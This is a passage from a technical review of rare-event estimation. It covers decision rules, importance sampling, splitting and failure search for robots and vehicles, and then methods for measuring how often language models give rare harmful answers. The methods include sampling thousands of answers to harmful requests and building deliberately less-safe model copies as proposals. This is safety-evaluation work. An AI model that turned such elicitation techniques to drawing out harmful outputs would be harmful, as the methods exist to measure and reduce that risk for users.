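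It does not avoid the other three. In Barrington's second case, a clinician can use a vaccine dose with a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient or one with a 1-in-1-million chance. Both risks fall below the clinician's threshold of 1 in 500,000, so the rule treats the doses as equally good. In 99.9% of cases, an agent that simulated each dose 1,000 times would see no deaths from either, so it would also have no preference.

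Barrington's third objection is that the rule ignores how bad an improbable outcome would be. His example is a car that would set off the world's nuclear warheads if it hit someone. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, a driver who follows the rule is as willing to use this car as a normal one. Tail discounting has a tie-breaker that can rule out the dangerous car, but only when the two cars' ordinary outcomes are exactly equal. If the dangerous car arrived one second sooner, a driver using tail discounting would choose it.

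The fourth objection is that ignoring a possibility distorts every other decision that depends on it. Suppose the delivery company can buy insurance for 0.01 units per trip that pays 50,000 after an accident on the shortcut. The insurance is worth about 5 units per trip, but a robot with no accident in its samples would count only the premium. It would also see no benefit in better brakes or a slower approach.

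Barrington argues that if a designer tried to answer the second and fourth objections by adjusting the threshold to suit the options available, adding an option could change the agent's ranking of the others. Planners with a fixed number of simulations already have this fault. A planner that divides 20,000 simulations equally between the usual route and the shortcut refuses the shortcut 63% of the time. If the engineers add 18 routes that are plainly worse than both, each route gets 1,000 simulations, and the planner refuses the shortcut only 10% of the time.

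Kosonen's main objection applies even to the more careful rules, tail discounting and stochastic discounting. She considers three prospects:

- A gives nothing for certain.
- B gives an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for certain.

Both rules prefer A to B, as almost anyone would. Now suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving C and a 2% chance of receiving either A or B, whichever it chooses in advance. With B, the chance of losing the million is 1%. If the agent ignores chances that small, it picks B, because B gives it a slightly better chance of $1. This switch from A to B violates independence, the principle that adding the same alternative to two prospects should not change which is better.

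An exploiter can profit from this reversal. The agent starts with the combination that contains B, and knows that if the 2% event occurs, it will be able to swap B for A and will do so. It now considers that swap undesirable, so it pays a small fee for a version that does not allow it. It ends up with the prospect it started with, minus the fee. Kosonen considers whether the agent could avoid the fee by resolving never to swap. But if the event occurred, the agent would then have to choose B over A and accept an even chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of one dollar.

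A sampling planner can make a similar mistake without any exploiter. Suppose a bridge is closed on 2% of the delivery robot's trips. When it is closed, the robot can either wait, which gains nothing, or cross the frozen river, which gains 1 unit half the time and loses 1,000,000 the other half. At the riverbank, 20 simulations of crossing are almost certain to include the loss, so the robot waits. At the depot, where the chance of the loss is only 1% per trip, 20 simulations miss it 82% of the time. The robot may then leave without the extra battery it would need in order to wait. Without that battery it has to cross whenever the bridge is closed, and so loses an average of 10,000 units per trip.

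Kosonen concludes that every version of probability discounting she examines has serious problems. The case for discounting is even weaker for most engineered agents. Philosophers turn to it to handle unlimited payoffs and probabilities that nobody can check. The robot's operators, however, know the size of the loss the shortcut could cause, can estimate its probability from accident records, and face the same risk many times.

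Pruss offers a partial remedy for repeated risks: trim the possible outcomes of whole policies instead of single choices. If 1,000 robots each make ten trips a day, a policy of always taking the shortcut leads to about 365 accidents a year. Even if the designer ignores the best and worst thousandth of possible years, each remaining year has roughly 300 to 430 accidents, and the company breaks even at 73. The designer would therefore reject the shortcut, though the same threshold applied to each trip would allow it. A designer who wants a threshold should set it for everything the fleet will do in its working life, then work out how small a risk each robot must consider on a single trip.

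## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A designer who sets an accident limit for a fleet needs to know how likely a robot is to have an accident. Plain simulation needs about a million trips to measure the shortcut's risk to within 10%, and Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a figure of 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure. Two families of methods, importance sampling and splitting, can need far fewer trips. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates both to the 1950s.

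### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then weights each sample to undo the change. Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and f(x) the quantity to average. This could be the return of a trip, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, in which case the average is the failure probability. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the average unchanged:

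μ = Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x)

The last expression is an average over draws from q. The estimate from N such draws is therefore

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where w is the importance weight. Every term has a mean of μ, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero.

Suppose the engineers simulate the shortcut with an accident on half of all trips.

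| Outcome | True probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful trip | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | +1 | +1.9998 |
| Accident | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | −50,000 | −10 |

The weighted returns average −4.0, the correct value. With 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.6, compared with about 50 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need roughly 700,000 samples to do as well. The same 100 samples also give the accident probability to within about 10%.

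The example is unusually easy because the engineers already know the accident's probability and can trigger the accident at will. Normally they know only the probabilities of possible causes, such as gusts, sensor errors and pedestrian movements, and need the simulator to find out which combinations end in an accident. The proposal then makes dangerous causes more common, and the weights come from the known probabilities of those causes.

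### Choosing a proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · [Σ f(x)² p(x)² / q(x) − μ²]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum inside the brackets cannot be smaller than (Σ |f(x)| p(x))². It reaches that minimum when

q*(x) ∝ |f(x)| p(x)

so the best proposal draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times its size. For the shortcut's return, this means an accident on 83% of trips. The standard error with 100 samples would then be 0.45, so drawing the accident half the time is already close to the best possible.

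When f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight then equals μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. Engineers can't construct this proposal without already knowing μ, but they can try to approximate it.

A good proposal has to cover every way to fail. Suppose half the shortcut's accidents come from ice and half from traffic, and the engineers' proposal makes ice common but produces a traffic accident only once in a million trips. The true probability of a traffic accident is 1 in 20,000, so its weight is 50. If the engineers sample trips in batches of 1,000, then 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no traffic accident and give an estimate about half the true value. The remaining batch contains one, which makes its estimate about 500 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, even though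 nearly every individual estimate is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

If engineers know of several ways a system can fail, they can build the proposal as a mixture with one component for each. Owen mentions work on an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) used a mixture for a simulated aeroplane with a 0.4% chance of hitting an obstacle. Fewer than 500 runs gave a usable estimate, whereas plain sampling with 500 runs would typically be off by about 70% of the true value.

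Engineers can also include the natural distribution p as one component of the mixture, which statisticians then call a defensive mixture. If p supplies a tenth of the samples, no weight can exceed 10. Schmerling recommends this as a catch-all for collisions that nobody foresaw, but the samples from p find those collisions no more often than plain sampling would. In the example with ice and traffic, 100 of the 1,000 trips would follow the natural distribution, and they would include a traffic accident in only about one batch in 200. The estimate from such a batch would be about 85 times too high, instead of 500 times. Most batches would still give an estimate of half the true value.

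### When a few samples carry the weight

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates.

Owen gives an example in which an obvious choice of proposal fails. A software project has ten tasks that should take 15 days in total, but each task's duration is random, and Owen wants the probability that the project takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations. Owen then used a proposal in which every task takes four times as long on average. The effective sample size of 10,000 runs was only 4.9, and one run had 43% of the weight.

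Applying the same factor to only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling. The earlier estimate, based on two overruns in 10,000 plain simulations, was about six times too high.

Effective sample size is usually calculated over all runs, but the weights of safe runs have no effect on the estimated failure probability. Engineers should therefore also calculate it for the failures alone. If one failure out of ten has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size of the ten is only about 1.2.

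### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997, finds a proposal automatically. It would be easy to fit a proposal to a collection of failures, but at the start there are none to fit it to. The method therefore begins with near misses and works up to failures:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal and calculate their weights.
2. Score each sample by how close it came to failure.
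3. Set a temporary threshold that only the top 10%, say, exceed, but never set it beyond the real one.
4. Fit a new proposal to the samples above the threshold, using their weights, and repeat.

Suppose gust speeds follow a normal distribution, and any gust more than four standard deviations above average topples the robot. The probability that a given gust topples it is about 1 in 32,000. If the method moves only the centre of the distribution, a typical run looks like this.

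| Round | Centre of the proposal | Temporary threshold | Share of gusts that topple the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 25% |
| Final estimate | 4.23 | none | 59% |

With 1,000 samples in each round, the final estimate is typically within about 7% of the true probability. Drawing all 4,000 samples from the natural distribution instead would produce no topples 88% of the time.

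The method can find one kind of failure and miss another. Owen tested it on two independent random inputs, where a failure occurs if either exceeds six standard deviations. The centre of the proposal moved toward one of the two failure regions, and the estimate was about half the true value. When a failure required both inputs to exceed the limit, there was only one failure region and the method worked well.

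### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities in the simulator unchanged and copies promising runs instead. It expresses the rare probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁) · … · P(Sₘ | Sₘ₋₁)

where each stage S is closer to the failure than the one before, and the last stage is the failure itself. For a collision, the stages might be smaller and smaller gaps between the robot and a pedestrian.

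A failure with a probability of one in a million can be divided into six stages, each reached from the one before with a probability of one in ten. The engineers start 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first stage. They discard the others, copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy toward the next stage with fresh random events. As Lukina, Esterle and colleagues explain in *ARES* (2016), the share of runs that reach each stage estimates its probability, and the product of the six shares estimates p.

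This takes 6,000 partial runs. If the stages were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million complete runs to match it. In practice the error is larger because many copies come from the same few runs and so resemble one another. The estimate is unbiased when the stages are fixed in advance, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. Versions that choose the stages during the simulation need separate checks.

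The stages also have to measure progress toward every kind of failure. If the engineers define them by the distance to the nearest pedestrian, splitting will discard a run in which the robot is about to slide into a canal with no pedestrian nearby.

Subset simulation is a related method for cases where the starting conditions determine the whole run. It makes small random changes to the starting conditions of the surviving runs instead of restarting them midway. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving systems, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques and that they named scenarios with very many variables as a key limitation.

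### Why long sequences are harder

A failure often results from many small disturbances in a row, such as a series of gusts and sensor errors. If a proposal changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of the run is the product of the weights at each step:

w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

Here d is the natural probability of the disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. The probabilities of the simulator's other behaviour cancel out, so engineers don't need to know them. But the products become extremely uneven across runs as the runs get longer.

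Suppose a gust has a 10% chance of hitting the robot at each step, and the proposal raises this to 20%. A step with a gust then has a weight of 0.5, and a step without one has 1.125. Over 100 steps, a run with 20 gusts, which is typical under the proposal, has a weight of 0.012. A run with ten gusts has a weight of 39, more than 3,000 times as much. On average, 10,000 runs of 100 steps are about as informative as 23 equally weighted ones. With 200 steps, the weights are so uneven that one or two runs usually dominate.

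One remedy is to change the probabilities only in states where a gust could cause a failure. If the robot is near a kerb on five of the 100 steps and the proposal makes gusts more likely only there, 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 7,400.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, trained a neural network to choose disturbances based on the state, using a version of the cross-entropy method that gradually raises the failure threshold. They tested it on a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright for 20 steps despite random pushes. The pendulum fell about once in 40,000 runs when the pushes came in five fixed sizes, and once in 51,000 when they could be any size.

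With 50,000 runs, plain sampling typically had an error about as large as the probability itself. The best learned proposals reduced the error to 10–11%. However, with pushes of any size, a single learned proposal usually found only one of the two directions the pendulum could fall. Its estimates were 51% too low on average and varied by only about two percentage points across ten trials. Training two proposals together corrected most of the error, because each specialized in one direction. In early experiments, the method failed when many disturbances acted at once.

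*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed Accelerated Policy Evaluation. This method treats the environment as an opponent that learns to cause failures, and it updates its estimate of the failure probability after every step instead of waiting for the run to end. In a small grid world where about 4 in 1,000 runs failed, it needed 552 runs to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

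In a harder test, a simulated car turned left across traffic and crashed with a probability of 1.7 in a million. After about 1,000 runs, 75% of the runs the method sampled ended in a crash. Plain sampling would need about 1.8 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But over five trials the method's estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so they gave little more than the order of magnitude. In a spacecraft-landing task, its estimates varied three times as much as plain sampling's.

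A version of the cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often in the left-turn tests, yet its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. The share of simulated runs that fail therefore doesn't indicate how accurate the estimate is.

### Newer estimators

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a successor called SPAIS on longer problems. SPAIS keeps a set of runs and repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. A replacement is more likely to be accepted if it has a high natural probability and comes close to failure. SPAIS then refits the proposal to the updated set, which avoids fitting it with weights that vary enormously.

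The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. PG-AIS is the 2022 method with the neural network.

| Problem | Steps | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
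| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

On both aircraft problems, PG-AIS's estimates were 91% too low on average. SPAIS did much better, partly because it found more of the important failures. For the F-16, it learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The smallest errors in the table are uncertain, because Delecki and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value could easily be off by 7%.

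These failures had probabilities of between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so the results don't show how accurate SPAIS would be for an event a thousand times rarer. More recent papers combine importance sampling with other techniques. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines it with subset simulation, and *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a cheap approximation of the simulator to guide the proposal distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds adaptive exploration to reach critical regions that plain sampling would rarely visit.

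### Searching for failures

Engineers often search for a failure directly instead of estimating its probability. They let an optimizer choose the gusts, sensor errors and other disturbances that bring the system closest to breaking a safety rule. To find a plausible failure, they can also reward the optimizer for choosing likely disturbances. The Stanford AI Lab describes minimizing

c(x) − λp(x)

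where c(x) is lower the closer the run x comes to failure, p(x) is the run's probability and λ sets how much that probability counts.

Such a search can find failures that plain Monte Carlo testing misses, as *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) showed by applying two learned methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. Engineers can then study those failures and fix their causes.

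Finding a failure does not reveal how often failures occur. Suppose the shortcut has 1,000 ways to go wrong, each with a probability of one in ten million. The search might return one of them, but the total probability of an accident is about 1,000 times higher. The number of failures found does not reveal their frequency either, because the optimizer steers toward failures and may return near-copies of the same one. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe, because the optimizer may have looked in the wrong place.

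An ordinary reinforcement learner tends to settle on the single path with the highest reward, but estimating a probability requires many rare paths in the right proportions. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (Rose, Mair and Garrahan, 2020) shows that adding a suitable penalty to the reward changes the learner's task to producing those paths. Engineers can also use the failures found by a search as starting points for a mixture proposal, with one component for each kind of failure, and then calculate the probability with importance weights.

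### Checking the estimate

A missed kind of failure is hard to notice because the failures that the proposal does find may have similar weights, which makes the effective sample size high and the standard error small. Suppose the shortcut's true accident probability were 1 in 40,000 and the proposal missed half the accidents. The estimate would be 1 in 80,000, and the robot would take a shortcut that it should refuse, since the break-even point is about 1 in 50,000.

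Repeating the calculation may not reveal the error either. In the pendulum experiment of Corso and colleagues, the ten trials with a single proposal agreed closely because each missed about half the failures. Engineers should therefore train several proposals from different starting points and compare the failures they find as well as the final estimates. If one proposal gives almost no probability to the failures another found, it has missed a way to fail. Pooling the samples, and weighting each sample x by p(x) divided by its average probability under all the proposals, then gives a better estimate.

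Several other checks are cheap:

- Report the largest share of the total weight that any single failure has, along with the effective sample size of the failures.
- Average the weights of all the runs, safe ones included. If the proposal covers every possible run, the average should be close to 1, and a much lower figure suggests that rare, heavily weighted runs are missing.
- Relax the definition of failure, for example from a fall to a lean of 20 degrees, until plain sampling can measure its probability, and see whether the two methods agree.
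- Add an artificial hazard of known probability without adjusting the proposal for it, and see whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

These checks cannot detect a failure that the simulator cannot produce. If wheels never come off in the simulator, no proposal distribution will produce an accident caused by a lost wheel. Schmerling notes that the accuracy of Monte Carlo methods depends on how faithful the simulation is. Engineers have to use accident reports, maintenance records and field trials to look for causes that the simulator leaves out.

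The simulator may also generate the event with the wrong probability. The estimate of 1 in 32,000 for a toppling gust assumed that gusts follow a normal distribution. If they instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, extreme gusts are more common and the probability is about 1 in 560. The cross-entropy estimate would still have a standard error of about 7%.

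Engineers can test how much such an assumption matters without new simulations by recalculating the weights of the existing runs with a different p. Owen warns that the effective sample size falls quickly as the new distribution moves away from the old one, so a large change requires new runs. Those runs should come from a proposal that produces extreme gusts at least as often as the new distribution does, or the strongest gusts will have very large weights.

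## Estimating rare failures of language models

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one answer in a billion did serious harm, there would be two or three serious incidents a day. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion answers, none of them seriously harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a billion. Most safety tests use hundreds or thousands of prompts and sample one or a few answers to each.

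Checking only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most probable answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

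### Success on one try and on every try

The same gap appears on harmless tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole family right if it answered each variant four times.

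GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all 16 answers in a family right 92.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same two measures. The gap between the models grew from 6.6 percentage points on a single try to 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over its answers, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did better because most of its errors fell on a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

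These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong. Six tries are also too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. A model that answers a question correctly all six times could still fail on it up to 39% of the time.

### Two different probabilities

A model's overall failure rate depends on both the prompt and the answer:

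P(failure) = Σ P(x) · P(failure | x)

where the sum runs over all possible prompts x. Suppose two models each fail once in a million requests. The first fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. The second fails once in a million answers on every prompt. A tester who samples a million answers to one ordinary prompt will almost certainly learn nothing about the first model's failure. A tester who tries a million prompts but always takes the most probable answer will never see the second model's failure.

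Researchers have mostly studied randomness in the prompt and randomness in the answer separately. Some estimate how often a random prompt leads to a failure when the model always gives its most probable answer. Others fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answers fail.

### Random prompts

Work on random prompts began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They defined eight distributions of prompts, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. They chose a particular next token to stand in for a real failure and estimated how often a random prompt would make the model pick it.

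The researchers tested three small models, with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion random prompts to obtain reference probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, with proposals that favour prompts likely to produce the target token. The first method treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to calculate a score s for how much each possible token would favour the target, and draws tokens from

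qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

where a lower T gives the score more influence. The second method changes one token at a time in a random walk and scores the whole prompt, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Both methods fail if they cannot find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate because all hashes are about equally likely.

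For such cases they proposed extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations.
2. Split each set of activations into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations.
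4. Calculate the share of these for which the model would choose the target token.

Pairing the two parts across 65,000 prompts gives about four billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than this extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

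The choice of error measure affects which method looks best. Squared error, the usual measure, is unsuitable because it rewards estimates of zero. If the true probability p is one in a billion, an estimate ten times too high has 81 times the squared error of an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

where p̂ is the estimate. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

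Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero, the shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 1.5, it penalizes both about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Whatever the settings, an estimator gets the best score by reporting the true probability.

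The table shows the losses for a true probability of one in a billion. The squared errors are in units of p², and the SPB losses use the paper's values of ε and its correction for the size of p.

| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| SPB, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 30 |
| SPB, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | about 3,000 |

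### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, draws a population of artificial activations, and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. At each stage, the method raises the threshold on this score and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the new threshold.

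On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of the methods depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, splitting was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate as the earlier extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the earlier extrapolation did better, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates. Without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

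A tester who is most worried about missing a danger might therefore prefer the method that overestimates, though its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds. Parulekar and Liu traced some of splitting's severe underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real activations. The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

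All these results come from tiny models and concern single output tokens. A real failure usually involves a whole answer or a series of actions, and the tokens in real prompts are not drawn independently.

### Fixed prompts and changed models

When the prompt is fixed, the proposal has to be a distribution over answers. Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of the target model as the proposal, made by adjusting its activations. They used a second model to judge which answers were harmful.

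On five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt, so they could not verify estimates of much smaller probabilities.

They also found that an estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. They reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

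*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* can estimate much smaller probabilities because it trains the proposal. It changes the parameters of a copy of the model in small steps, using an objective that rewards making the event more likely and penalizes moving away from the original model. The penalty grows or shrinks during training depending on how uneven the importance weights are. After training, the method draws new answers from the copy and weights them as before.

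The paper tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers chose such events because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities. Along an ordinary answer, they added up the probability the model gave to the target token at each step until it first appeared:

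Σ P(target token | text so far)

The average of this sum over many answers equals the probability of the event, and every answer contributes to the average, even if the token never appears in that answer. For events as rare as one in a billion, the standard error was about 1%. If a failure always involves one specific token, a tester can use this formula directly, without a proposal.

For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained copy of GPT-2 gave estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. For 50-token answers and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including training, the method used less than 1/800 as much computation as plain sampling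 for events in this range.

The method saved much less computing for events that required several tokens. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, it used 35 times less computing than plain sampling for an event with a probability of about one in 800,000. For an event that occurred in one answer in 390, it used 59 times more, because training took more computing than the method saved.

The method needs a training signal related to the failure, but not examples of it. If the signal favours only some of the ways to fail, the copy may produce too few of the others, and the estimate may be far too low.

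### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues avoid training a proposal by sampling only from the original model and redistributing effort while it writes:

1. Start many answers, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. Extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Copy or drop answers until each group has about the same number, keeping each group's total weight unchanged.
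5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look worrying. After step 4, there are 50 copies of the worrying answers with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 harmless-looking ones with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

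The estimate is unbiased no matter how the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues got their best results by grouping answers by the model's activations early on, when the text reveals little, and by a harmfulness score later.

The main experiment estimated how often a 33-million-parameter story-writing model produced a toxic story from one opening. The reference probability was one in 80,000. With the best settings, the average of 40 estimates was within 1–4% of that value, and the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Using the harmfulness score alone was worse than plain sampling.

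The estimates are less precise than the 1–4% figure suggests. Each used 14,336 samples and was typically off by more than the probability being estimated. Even the average of 40 such estimates has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference probability is based on only 13 toxic stories. These results therefore don't show that weighted ensembles are more accurate than the proposal methods Liu and colleagues compared them with, whose average estimates were 10% and 35% too high.

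On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates differed from the reference values by 14–26% in three categories of harmful request. But failures in these categories occurred in 0.25–3.8% of answers, and plain sampling with the same number of samples (1,024) would typically estimate a failure rate of 2.6% to within about 20% of its value.

The clearest advantage of weighted ensembles is that a tester can reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story, estimates from the best ensemble settings were still within about 2% of the new reference value. The two proposal methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

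Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take another approach to whole answers in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Their program repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that unusual answers become more common. They used it to study how often an 8-million-parameter story model writes text that is very hard to read. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* later tried the method on its own test events. The method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

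### Forecasting the worst prompt

A company needs to know the risk across all the prompts its users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from a small sample of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

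The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest prompts, the theory predicts a straight line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, ten have an elicitation probability p above 1 in 1,000,000, and one of those ten has a p above 1 in 10,000. Between these thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

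The researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using prompts that asked about dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 from 900. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

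The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers.

The same method can estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

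1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

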